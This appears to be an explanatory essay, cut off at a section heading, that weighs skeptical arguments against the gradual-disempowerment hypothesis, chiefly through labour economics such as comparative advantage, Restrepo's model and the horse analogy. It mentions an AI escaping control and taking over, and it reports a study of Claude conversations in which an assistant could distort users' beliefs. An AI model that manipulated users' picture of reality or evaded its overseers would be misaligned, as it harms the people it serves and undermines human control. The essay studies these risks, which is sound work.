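# Is gradual disempowerment by AI unlikely or manageable? The skeptical arguments and the replies

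## What is gradual disempowerment, and what must a skeptic deny?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces people in one role after another, without any AI system seizing power. Most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with abrupt events, such as somebody using AI to build a pathogen or an AI system with its own goals escaping its operators' control and taking over. Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues described a slower route to a comparable outcome in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They circulated the argument in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed version at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

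Proponents of the argument consider gradual disempowerment a serious risk, while skeptics think it is unlikely or that societies can manage it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses the argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls the process gradual only in comparison with a sudden takeover, and thinks it could finish in a fairly small number of years. Neither side takes "gradual" to mean that the process would take generations.

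### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why governments, markets and cultures often produce what people want. The first is explicit control, in which people deliberately steer institutions by voting, buying, owning or suing. The second is implicit alignment. Institutions depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight wars, so they have a reason to keep people fed, schooled and tolerably content even when nobody is steering them.

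Implicit alignment is hard to notice because nobody has lived without it. David Duvenaud, one of the six authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." The closest real case to its absence is the rentier state, which lives on oil income and needs its citizens' labour much less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) relies on this comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, but overstates it. Most Saudis do not live in abject poverty, since oil money pays for many public jobs and services. The Gulf monarchies are better evidence for the narrower point that a state can keep its citizens comfortable and still give them little say in government.

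In this argument, AI replaces the people whom institutions need. In the economy, firms give AI the work it can do better or more cheaply, and later the decisions about what to make and whom to buy from. People who earn less also spend less, so they lose influence as consumers as well as workers.

Culture has so far depended on people to carry it, so a creed that killed its followers or left them unable to feed themselves tended to die with them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disagrees with much of the argument but accepts that once AI does the productive work, ideas can spread that would previously have ruined the groups holding them. By then, AI systems would also be making much of what people read and watch, and acting as companions to many of them.

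The state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If its revenue comes from AI companies and AI systems do its paperwork, it loses a practical reason to listen to the public. Mowshowitz thinks "Gradual Disempowerment" underplays the physical side of this. People can threaten to strike, rebel or not turn up for work, but that threat weakens as they are no longer needed for the work.

The argument holds that losses of human influence in one domain deepen losses in the others. A company that profits from replacing staff has the money and the motive to lobby for rules that make replacement easier, and to pay for messages that make it seem normal. The new rules and attitudes then speed up further replacement. People can ordinarily use one domain to correct another, as when voters tax an industry that has grown too strong, but on this account voters are losing influence over the state at the same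 time.

Davidson reasonably wondered why the three domains wouldn't support each other if they are tightly coupled and start out in decent shape. People with money would keep paying for culture they like and politicians who listen to them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally that the feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Both have found a real gap, since coupling amplifies a trend but doesn't set its direction. The direction has to come from a separate claim, that competition rewards whoever replaces people fastest, and the argument depends mostly on that claim.

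### The argument as six premises

Kulveit and colleagues organise their paper around six claims, mostly about how societal systems stay aligned with people and how they drift out of alignment. The argument is easier to test as a chain of premises, each of which a person could sensibly deny.

1. AI becomes competitive at most roles. It does most of what people do in firms, studios and ministries, about as well or better, at a lower cost.
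2. Competition drives delegation. Delegation means letting an AI system do or decide what a person did or decided before. A firm, party or army that holds back loses to one that does not. Mowshowitz adds an assumption that he thinks the authors left unstated: the winners will let their AI systems run without an owner checking each decision, because checking is slow.
3. People lose leverage. Leverage is the ability to get one's interests served because others need one's work, money, vote or consent.
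4. Explicit control does not make up the loss. Elections, shareholdings and courts still exist, but people cannot get enough out of them to replace the leverage they had.
5. Correction comes too late. By the time the loss is plain, those who would reverse it no longer have the means.
6. The loss reaches nearly everyone and lasts.

Misalignment is deliberately absent from the list. The term means that an AI system pursues something other than what the people it acts for want, and Kulveit and colleagues hold that gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system did what its developers intended. Davidson doubts this. He guesses that all humans losing power after engineers have solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration (a few people holding most of the power) or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

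The conclusion depends on all six premises, so a skeptic needs only one of them to be false. That premise must stay false, though, because if it becomes true after fifteen years, disempowerment is only delayed.

Some skeptics call gradual disempowerment unlikely, meaning that some step in the process would fail to happen even if nobody tried to prevent it. Others call it manageable, meaning that it might well happen if left alone, but people can act to stop it.

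| Skeptical argument | Premise denied | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative advantage keeps people in paid work even if AI is better at everything | 3 | Unlikely |
| New kinds of work appear as old ones go | 3 | Unlikely |
| Buyers want some things made or done by a person | 1 | Unlikely |
| People own the capital and so collect the income | 4 | Unlikely, or manageable where it takes redistribution |
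| Organisations adopt AI slowly | 2 | Unlikely |
| The law keeps a person in charge | 2 and 4 | Manageable |
| Institutions adapt, as they have before | 4 | Manageable |
| The public resists | 2 and 5 | Either |
| A slow process leaves time to correct it | 5 | Manageable |
| A few people would keep their power | 6 | Neither: it predicts a different bad outcome |

Economists who appeal to comparative advantage can accept premise 1 in full. They deny that being worse at everything leaves a person with nothing others need, because under the theory the weaker producer still has something worth selling. The argument from public resistance could be a case for thinking disempowerment unlikely or for thinking it manageable. Jedlička expects conflict to break out whether or not anyone plans it, which would make a smooth slide into disempowerment improbable, while a campaigner who wants to organise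 that conflict is offering a way to manage the problem.

A skeptic who calls gradual disempowerment manageable must also show that someone would manage it while they still can. The token-tax proposal, for example, assumes nearly all of the mechanism and recommends taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Under the proposal, governments must pass the tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens who no longer fund them. The remedy therefore works only if premise 5 is false, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues also propose remedies, including a progressive tax on AI revenue, human oversight of key decisions and limits on what AI systems may own, but they add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A proponent and a "manageable" skeptic may therefore agree on the mechanism and even on the first few laws to pass, and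 disagree mainly about whether those laws would remain effective.

### Delegation is not yet disempowerment

A client in a lawsuit leaves nearly everything to her lawyer, who chooses the arguments, drafts the filings and speaks in court. She may not understand much of what the lawyer does, but she still has power over her case because she set the aim, can tell roughly whether she is getting it, and can dismiss the lawyer and hire another.

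Now suppose that every other lawyer works the same way, that the case has become too complicated for her to assess, and that changing lawyers partway through would guarantee that she loses. She still signs every document and delegates no more than before, but she can no longer take the decision back.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) builds this into its definition of permanent disempowerment. People who survive are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means to restore it. Dependence on AI need not lead to either. Formal authority is a poor guide to real influence, since people can keep the authority after losing the influence. Figures on how much work people have passed to AI are thus evidence for premise 2, but they offer little support for premise 3 until someone shows that those people could not take the work back,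 or could not get what they wanted if they tried.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for individuals. Two of the original paper's six authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on it. The study counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Deferring to an adviser or losing a skill does not qualify by itself. For example, someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS receiver has lost no power in this sense.

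The researchers then looked for the potential for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. The most common severe type, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate or severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which is evidence against the view that customer choice alone will remove the harm.

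All this concerns a person's control over her own beliefs and choices, which is narrower than humanity's control over its institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two, though it is so far a conjecture. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the teams' output drifts from what their human members value, the drift spreads into the economy and culture.

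Delegating some decisions to AI may increase people's power. Davidson objects that the original paper treats handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could handle hard problems better and so increase people's effective control of their situation. A client with a good lawyer usually gets more of what she wants than someone who represents herself. Davidson thinks refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

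Kulveit replied by asking whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's systems serve the government as an institution, its human leaders end up rubber-stamping what the systems decide. If the systems serve one person, such as a president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship. As an illustration, he pointed to Britain's tax office, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king, who once had considerable say over it, now has almost none. Davidson asked why the leaders would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power without noticing, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. That is a fair criticism of the example, but Kulveit's question still stands, because a ministry has millions of clients who disagree about what they want, whereas the lawsuit has only one.

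### How much control do people have now?

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper by asking, in a line Mowshowitz quotes, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Political scientists have measured how often governments do what the public wants. Matsusaka (2025) reports that specific policies in the United States match the majority's preference only about half the time, and in his own data legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. Their most quoted result, as given by the CPS Blog, is that when 80% of average Americans favour a change, they get it about 40% of the time. The wider literature is more encouraging. Lindqvist, Persson and Sundell (2025) summarise it as showing that politicians in the United States and Europe generally do respond to the public, especially on prominent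 issues, though some studies find that affluent citizens get their way more often.

Courts and procedures exist partly to ensure that a majority cannot count on forcing a particular company to switch off a particular data centre. But a very large majority that cares a great deal can usually get a law passed. The public's present control lies somewhere between these two cases, and Kulveit and colleagues do not say where. They assert that societal systems are "fairly aligned" with human preferences. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* criticizes this, noting that a footnote weakens the claim and asking how much alignment the decline is supposed to start from. Its author, who is not a skeptic, suspects that the decline began before AI and will make dependence on AI worse.

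The objection succeeds against any proponent who cites an unresponsive government as evidence, because weak control today doesn't show that control has declined. Proponents have to name something that people have now, show that it is shrinking, and show that AI is part of the reason. Mowshowitz names a minimum level of human influence. He concedes that no one was ever in charge, but argues that human decisions taken together shaped what happened, and that people eventually changed or replaced institutions that failed them badly enough. He expects people to lose this influence.

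The figures on majorities also give the proponents some support. If voting delivers what most people want only about half the time, something else probably accounts for how well people live in rich democracies, and an obvious candidate is that their labour is needed. That would make premise 4 easier to believe, because explicit control would have to protect people's welfare alone, which it has never done. But habit, law or plain decency could also explain how well people live. Pensioners are the hard case for the proponents, because rich democracies look after tens of millions of them without needing their labour any longer. Yet pensioners also vote in large numbers and have children who work, so their comfort doesn't show whether voting or being needed protects them.

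## Does comparative advantage guarantee people well-paid work?

Economists who expect people to keep working, however good AI becomes, usually appeal to comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good when making it means giving up less of other goods than it would for anyone else. Even a producer that is worse at making everything can have one. No producer can have a comparative advantage in every good, so people will always have one in something. This is the reason for denying premise 3, that people lose their leverage.

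The best-known version of this argument comes from the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He assumes that AI will one day beat people at every task. But AI will still need compute, the processing power of chips in data centres, and the supply at any moment is limited, so using it for one task leaves less for others. People's work uses no compute, so Smith expects employers to put AI where it earns most and hire people for much of the rest. His analogy is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals.

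### A worked example

Suppose an hour of compute can produce 100 market analyses or 200 letters, while an hour of a person's time produces 1 analysis or 10 letters.

| One hour of | Analyses | or letters | Letters given up per analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| A person's time | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The machine is 100 times as fast as a person at analyses and 20 times as fast at letters. It takes three minutes to write ten letters, and in that time it could produce 5 analyses. The person should therefore spend her hour writing the ten letters, because that frees the machine to produce those 5 analyses, and she could produce only 1 in the same hour.

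Her hour saves 0.05 compute-hours, so no employer will pay more than 5% of the price of a compute-hour for it. She can earn up to $50 if a compute-hour sells for $1,000, but only up to 50 cents if it sells for $10. She may also earn less than this limit. If enough people wrote letters, the machines would stop writing them and the price of a letter would fall. Her hourly pay would fall with it until it reached 1% of the price of a compute-hour, when she could earn as much making analyses.

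Now suppose engineers make the AI ten times better at both tasks. Her ceiling falls to 0.5% of a compute-hour, but a compute-hour now yields 2,000 letters, so her share is still 10 letters. Measured in letters or analyses, her pay hasn't changed. Whether she can live on it depends on how much food and rent ten letters will buy, which comparative advantage doesn't determine. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind accepts that comparative advantage would leave some tasks for people, but points out that no economic law makes the wage for those tasks large enough to live on.

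Smith's critics argued that compute would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. He replied that abundance can't eliminate comparative advantage, because a richer society wants more from AI, so using AI for anything except its best use means giving up more. If income reached $10 million per person, Smith writes, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut. He is right that compute will always have some alternative use, but the letter-writer's wage depends on the value of one more compute-hour, which can stay flat or fall while the total value of AI's output keeps rising.

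### Smith's own caveat

Scarce compute protects people only because they don't need it themselves, but they do need energy and land. Smith concedes that if the owners of AI could turn energy into ever more compute, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or even food. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because chip factories are very hard to build (by a rule of thumb called Rock's law, their cost doubles every four years), so something other than energy may limit compute. He also expects governments to intervene before people starve.

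In a March 2024 email exchange, Steve Newman asked Noah Smith why, if growth were the only aim, anyone would spend resources on feeding workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith replied that the answer depends on technology. According to Newman's *Conversation with Noah Smith*, the two then agreed that people would be fine if nature limited the growth of AI, if governments limited it, for instance by rationing electricity to data centres, or if governments shared out the wealth. Without any of these, a potentially large part of the population could end up in misery. Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced the full range of human skills.

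When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he described it as a case for some legal limit on data centres. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* he still favours limiting the physical resources that go to AI in the long run, but warns that bans now would cut off the main source of American growth. His argument began as a reason to think disempowerment unlikely, but in its careful form it is a plan for managing disempowerment. That plan works only if governments are willing to restrain a very profitable industry for the sake of people it no longer needs.

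### Restrepo's model

The most useful formal treatment is *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo. He assumes that engineers develop AGI, meaning AI able to do all economically valuable work, whether or not it is cheap enough to use everywhere. He also assumes that the world's compute grows without limit. He then works out which work people and AI would each do, and what that work would pay.

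He first divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing forever unless either the quantity or the price of bottleneck work does too. His candidates for this kind include producing energy, feeding people, science and national defence. Supplementary work is anything the economy could keep growing without having more of, such as crafts, hospitality, customer support and, he suspects, academic economics.

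Restrepo shows why machines eventually work in every bottleneck, with or without people alongside, though a reader of Smith might expect machines to take some bottlenecks and people the others. If machines make all the steel and people grow all the food, steel output rises as compute grows each year, while the number of farmers stays the same. Food becomes so scarce relative to steel that it becomes worthwhile to move some compute into farming. The same thing happens in every bottleneck. This is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, in which a huge country trading with a tiny one normally makes both goods and its costs set both prices. The letter-writer was in the tiny country's position, since her 5% ceiling came from machines that could write letters too.

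Once machines work in every bottleneck, production changes form. Before AGI, labour and compute multiply each other, so a worker with a computer produces more and a computer with no workers produces nothing. Afterwards they add. A person who does a task saves the compute that a machine would have used on it, so the economy can count her as that much extra compute and put everything into one pool. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

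Y = A × (machine compute + human compute),

where A is the output from one more unit of compute. The wage follows directly:

W(s) = A × CEU(s).

Here s is a skill, and CEU(s), its "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to replace a person with that skill in whichever of her possible tasks requires the most compute. For the letter-writer it is 0.05 compute-hours per hour. People in supplementary jobs that have not been automated earn less than this formula gives, because if they charged more, automating their work would be profitable. These jobs remain unautomated because so many people are available to do them that wages are low.

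So wages settle at a positive level while output keeps growing with compute. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, tends to zero. When Restrepo lets AI do science too, improving technology multiplies the value of all compute, including human compute. His equations then imply that wages keep rising, though the labour share still tends to zero. Smith could therefore be right that pay will rise, but because technology improves rather than because a richer society wants more AI.

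### How fast would labour's share shrink?

Restrepo also gives an upper bound on labour's share of income, which is human compute divided by the total of human and machine compute. He measures both in flops, the number of basic arithmetic steps performed per second, and cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ flops for one human brain.

In this model, the upper limit on labour's share depends heavily on the computing power of the human brain, which neuroscientists know only to within a factor of a hundred. Suppose there are 8 billion people and machines with a total of 10²⁷ flops. If each person contributes 10¹⁶ flops, people total 8 × 10²⁵, and labour's share can be at most about 7%. If each contributes 10¹⁸, they total 8 × 10²⁷, and the limit is about 89%. Restrepo puts today's machines at 10²¹ flops, roughly a thousand times the figure for 2007. At that pace, they would reach 10²⁷ in another three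 or four decades.

The brain's compute is also a poor proxy for the compute a machine would need to do the same job, which is what the wage formula uses. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) estimates that reasoning tasks take a language model like GPT-4 10¹¹ to 10¹³ flops. If machines needed no more than 10¹³ flops to do anything each of 8 billion people could do, the bound would fall below 0.01%. Moravec's paradox is the observation that moving and perceiving, which people find easy, take far more computation than mathematics, which they find hard. Under the extended model, people could keep the physical jobs, and a positive labour share, for a long time. The share stays positive forever only if compute stops growing or machines can never do some physical work at any price.

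### Do workers gain?

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were before it. He imagines a small group of workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing things the old way. They would produce as much as people did before AGI. If that were worth more than their wages outside the zone, moving them would raise total output, and competitive markets would already have moved them. So wages outside the zone must be at least as high as they were before AGI.

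The proof is narrower than it seems. It covers total wages, so particular workers can lose heavily. It compares them with wages in an economy that has no computers at all. It also assumes that human skill and compute are the only scarce resources. If land were scarce too, the people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. Restrepo acknowledges this and replies that wages and land rents combined would still rise. That is true in his model, but it doesn't help a worker who owns no land.

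In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gains to workers "much less assured". They prefer to compare full automation with today's partial automation, and they cite research showing that wages fell when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They doubt that doubling labour and compute would double output if rare-earth minerals ran short. They also question Restrepo's assumption about continued growth in compute. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and most of AI's recent progress came from spending more on compute. If that spending stalls, workers would keep a larger share of income for longer.

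Their political objection bears most directly on gradual disempowerment. Restrepo assumes that workers receive the value of what they add. Thompson and colleagues reply that the shareholders of AGI companies might become powerful enough to change how the economy divides its income. Markets pay people for the value they add only under laws that somebody enforces, and proponents of the disempowerment argument doubt whether those laws would keep serving workers.

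Wages also depend on how full automation comes about. Restrepo finds that if a lack of compute holds automation back, total wages rise smoothly and each trade has time to adjust. If compute is plentiful but methods are lacking, a trade can earn a large premium until its last task is automated, then lose that premium suddenly. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, describes a similar collapse if the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. If there are enough tasks of ever greater complexity, wages may rise forever. According to *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Kulveit and colleagues modelled the only chart in their paper on the scenario with the upper limit.

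### What happened to the horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too, but by 1960 the American horse population had fallen 85% from its peak. In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used their fate as a warning to workers. Most economists now dismiss the analogy, partly because his forecast of mass unemployment did not come true.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* looks at the centuries when technology was good for horses. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, and the demand for transport grew to match. When the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches between the cities fell from 29 to one within about three years. But horses still carried passengers and goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. By 1900, people had been wrongly predicting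 the end of the working horse for a long time. The internal combustion engine then arrived, and it could eventually do nearly everything a horse did.

The essay gives an example similar to the one with letters. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (one ton-mile is a ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if hauling 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer does better without the horse. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but that didn't save the horses. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time didn't get cheaper along with the hay. The human equivalents would be rent and medical care, the living costs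 that people in rich countries already complain about most.

An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) uses the example of horses to question a reassurance economists often give. They argue that when machines cut prices, consumers spend the savings on other things, which creates work for people who lost their jobs. The same reasoning applied to horses, whose work paid for their oats and grooming, yet machines still replaced them.

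Tabarrok (2025), in *What about the horses*, gives three reasons why people differ from horses. He says engines beat horses by about the same factor at everything, whereas AI's lead over people varies from task to task. People can also use new tools, unlike horses, which can't drive tractors. Finally, people own the machines and will spend part of the proceeds on things that people make.

His point about uneven leads isn't enough to support his conclusion. The machine's lead over the letter-writer was uneven, 100 to 1 in one task and 20 to 1 in the other, and her pay still couldn't exceed 5% of the price of a compute-hour. Tools are a better argument, because software that let her write 100 letters an hour instead of 10 would raise that ceiling to 50%, provided it didn't also speed up the machine. Whether spending would flow towards human work and who would own the machines are large, separate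 questions.

Commenters on Tabarrok's essay replied that a person needs something like 100 watts just to stay alive, so if an AI can do the job better on 10, an employer would rather power more AIs than feed a worker. One added that raising a new worker takes about twenty years and $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes about twenty minutes. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* shows that two standard economic ideas conflict when applied to AI. The first is that having more people doesn't make labour worthless in the long run, because people find new things to do. The second is that when demand rises for a product that can be mass-produced, experience in making it drives its cost down. An AI worker is both labour and a product, so the first idea implies that the price of its work should hold up, while the second implies that it should collapse.

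Albrecht (2026) gives the most thorough recent reply to the horse analogy in *You are not a horse*. He argues that human labour would become obsolete, as horses did, only if no spending paid for human work at any stage, from the farm to the cleaning of the shop. If AI takes over 85% of the economy and 30% of spending on the remaining 15% still goes to human labour, workers receive at least 4.5% of income (0.15 × 0.30). He adds that labour's share of income can fall without demand for labour falling. If the share dropped from about 60% to 4.5%, total pay would still rise as long as the economy grew more than about thirteenfold.

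The arithmetic is correct and the warning is useful, but Albrecht sets his opponents a very demanding test. The horse population never reached zero either, yet an 85% fall was enough to make horses irrelevant to how farms and cities ran. Proponents of gradual disempowerment need to show only a similar loss of relevance for people.

### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett (2025) guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling that low within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He argues that an extra worker adds less when many workers already share the same land and equipment, and AGI would add billions of workers. If all workers were human, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because hunger would reduce the number of workers until pay recovered. With AGI, the machines' running costs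 would set the wage instead, and those might be lower than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett has two versions of the argument, one much stronger than the other. Suppose that labour accounts for 60% of output, equipment for 30% and land for 10% in the production function he uses, and that technology doesn't improve. If AI workers and equipment both multiply a thousandfold while land stays fixed, wages only halve. Both would have to multiply ten-billion-fold to cut wages to a tenth. But if AI workers multiply a thousandfold and the equipment doesn't keep up, wages fall by about 94%. The short-run danger therefore comes mainly from software spreading faster than anyone can build railways and factories, and Barnett himself expects better technology to offset it for many years. The long-run danger depends on land. It looks small in this function because other inputs can always replace land,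 which is not true of growing food.

Philip Trammell found that most claims that full automation must lower wages rely on an unstated assumption about fixed resources. Full automation would raise output but shrink labour's share of it, so wages could rise or fall. If AI and people are perfect substitutes and output doubles when inputs double, wages stagnate instead of collapsing. Trammell considers the doubling assumption a reasonable approximation, at least for an economy not too different from today's, because natural resources account for a small share of income today.

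But Trammell also describes how wages could fall even without a shortage of land. Investors put money where it earns most. If a fully automated workshop becomes far more profitable than one with people in it, they stop buying tools for people, and people with poor tools produce little. In his example, wages fall towards zero as automated production improves, unless the technology that helps human workers improves quickly too. This also exposes a weakness in Restrepo's proof that workers gain, which assumes that people in the zone without AGI need no equipment. Real workers would need equipment and would have to outbid automated businesses for it.

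Job counts would be a poor warning of falling wages. In simulations reported in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI lowers human wages without putting anyone out of work, because people are still worth hiring once their pay adjusts to the cost of compute. They keep working until the pay is no better than their alternatives.

Barnett says explicitly that low wages need not mean poverty. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) later argues that living standards would rise sharply as wages collapsed, and that people would live on other income, including returns on investments. Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though otherwise skeptical, also grants that people will stop earning wages and bases its case on the capital they own. Two of the most optimistic positions in the debate therefore no longer rely on comparative advantage at all.

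### Who would be hurt if people stopped work?

Even if the optimists about wages are right and everyone earns a good living, workers could still have little leverage. A wage reflects what one more worker adds, whereas leverage depends on what other people would lose if workers all stopped working at once.

Consider an economy that produces 100 units, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to the owners of machines. Suppose first that labour and machines make each other more productive and that production needs both, as is broadly true today. If half the workers go on strike, output falls to about 66, and the owners' income falls from 40 to about 26. If all the workers stop, the owners get nothing, so they have a strong reason to settle.

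If the split stays the same but the outputs of labour and machines simply add together, as in Restrepo's economy after AGI, a strike hurts only the workers, even though they had been earning most of the national income. If half of them strike, output falls to 70, and the missing 30 units are the wages the strikers have given up. The owners still receive 40, and they would receive the same if everyone walked out. Restrepo discusses this change in terms of meaning. Work used to give people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed." A proponent of gradual disempowerment would see the same result as a loss of power, because workers could no longer hurt the owners by striking.

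Real strikers would have somewhat more leverage than Restrepo's result suggests, because it describes an economy that has had time to reassign its machines. A sudden walkout could be expensive until that happened. It would also reduce revenue for governments that tax wages, so workers would have far more leverage over the state if wages made up 60% of national income than if they made up 7%. Some people might also hold jobs that are too risky to leave unfilled. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will retain value as verifiers of last resort, because unchecked AI output exposes companies to liability, but it describes the human advantage as precarious, since AI is also getting better at measuring and checking.

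To regain the leverage they have now, people would need work that the economy cannot grow without and that machines cannot do at any affordable price. Comparative advantage can't provide such work. The theory implies only that people will have the tasks at which they are least bad, so the work they need would have to be of a new kind.

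## Will new kinds of human work keep appearing?

Machines have been taking over people's tasks for more than two centuries, yet most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain this by two opposing effects. Displacement occurs when machines take over tasks that people used to do, which reduces the demand for labour. Reinstatement occurs when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, which raises the demand for labour and the labour share. A skeptic who denies premise 3, that people lose their leverage, can therefore accept that AI will do everything people do today, as long as enough new tasks keep appearing for people.

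Acemoglu and Restrepo don't treat this balance as automatic. Employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their paper than it had earlier. They attribute the slowdown to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

### Job titles since 1940

The best evidence for reinstatement comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added to a US Census Bureau index since 1940. Clerks at the bureau use the index to sort the job descriptions people write on their forms. When several people write in a job that the clerks can't match, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. They added "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. The researchers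 compared each decade's index with the one before and excluded new titles that only reworded old ones.

The Census Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues estimated it. If 60 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, they count 60% of its workers as doing new work. They checked this method against the 1940 census, for which they had people's original answers. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of workers in those titles, but the relationship was less than one for one, so the estimates are rough.

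People also tend to read too much into the figure, as Tawil (2026) does in *The AI Labor Debate* by writing that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. A job can be new to the index without being a new profession. Restaurants had sommeliers long before 2010, for example, but too few for the index to include them. Autor and colleagues say that new work is often a specialism within an old activity, or a niche that has grown. An electrician who installs solar panels is still an electrician. Such specialisms did give people paid work as machines took over other tasks, which is what the skeptic's argument requires, but fewer of the jobs were wholly new human activities than the 60% figure suggests.

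The same researchers also studied where new job titles come from by matching the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 to occupations. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces. A method for strengthening fingernails, for example, matched the occupation that includes nail technicians. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers carry out, as an automatic mail-processing machine resembles the work of mail handlers. New titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents produced no new titles and reduced employment. The results held when the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to separate cause from effect.

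New work came from rising demand and from inventions that augment workers, which counts against the popular claim that automation creates the jobs that replace the ones it destroys. Automation's damage to demand for labour also seems to have grown over the past four decades, while the benefit from augmentation has not. Autor and colleagues warn, however, that their patent measures are too crude to settle this. Before 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices at middling pay. Since then it has mostly been professional work, followed by low-paid services.

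### Who gets a new task?

A new task becomes human work only if people can do it better or more cheaply than machines when it appears. For most of history this was nearly guaranteed. A loom could only weave, and engineers needed years to build a machine for anything else, so new tasks went to people first. According to Tawil, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that earlier machines left people with clear roles such as loading raw materials, whereas AI threatens junior workers in many fields at once and is quickly overcoming its weaknesses. An AI system that can already do most kinds of office work may be able to do a new kind as soon as somebody thinks of it.

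How long people keep a task also matters. Suppose four new human tasks appear every year. If people keep each one for 25 years before machines take it over, there will be about 100 human tasks at any time, but if they keep each one for only five years, there will be about 20. The census index is a poor measure of how long tasks last, because the Bureau doesn't systematically remove titles that have died out. Training for short-lived tasks would also be less worthwhile. Tawil cites research on a large American retraining programme whose benefits faded over time, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete.

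Skeptics can reply that jobs are hard to divide into separate tasks. A financial manager could leave the modelling to AI and keep the investment decisions, but may still want an analyst who can explain the model and argue about it. Employers may also use machines to do more instead of employing fewer people. Tawil describes a study in which Finnish firms that bought automated equipment between 1994 and 2018 increased their employment by 23%, because they used it to make new products. Competitors may have lost jobs as a result, though, so the figure doesn't show that total employment rose. David Autor, who led the research on job titles, has argued that AI could restore middle-class work, but he calls this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible."

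AI has started to create new tasks. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Where employers had not promoted chatbots, about 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% where employers had. The new tasks included drafting content, checking AI output and writing rules for AI use. These are real cases of reinstatement, but they may not last, because better AI could take over much of the drafting and checking. Tasks that stay human because customers want a person are different, since they don't depend on what AI can do.

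### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

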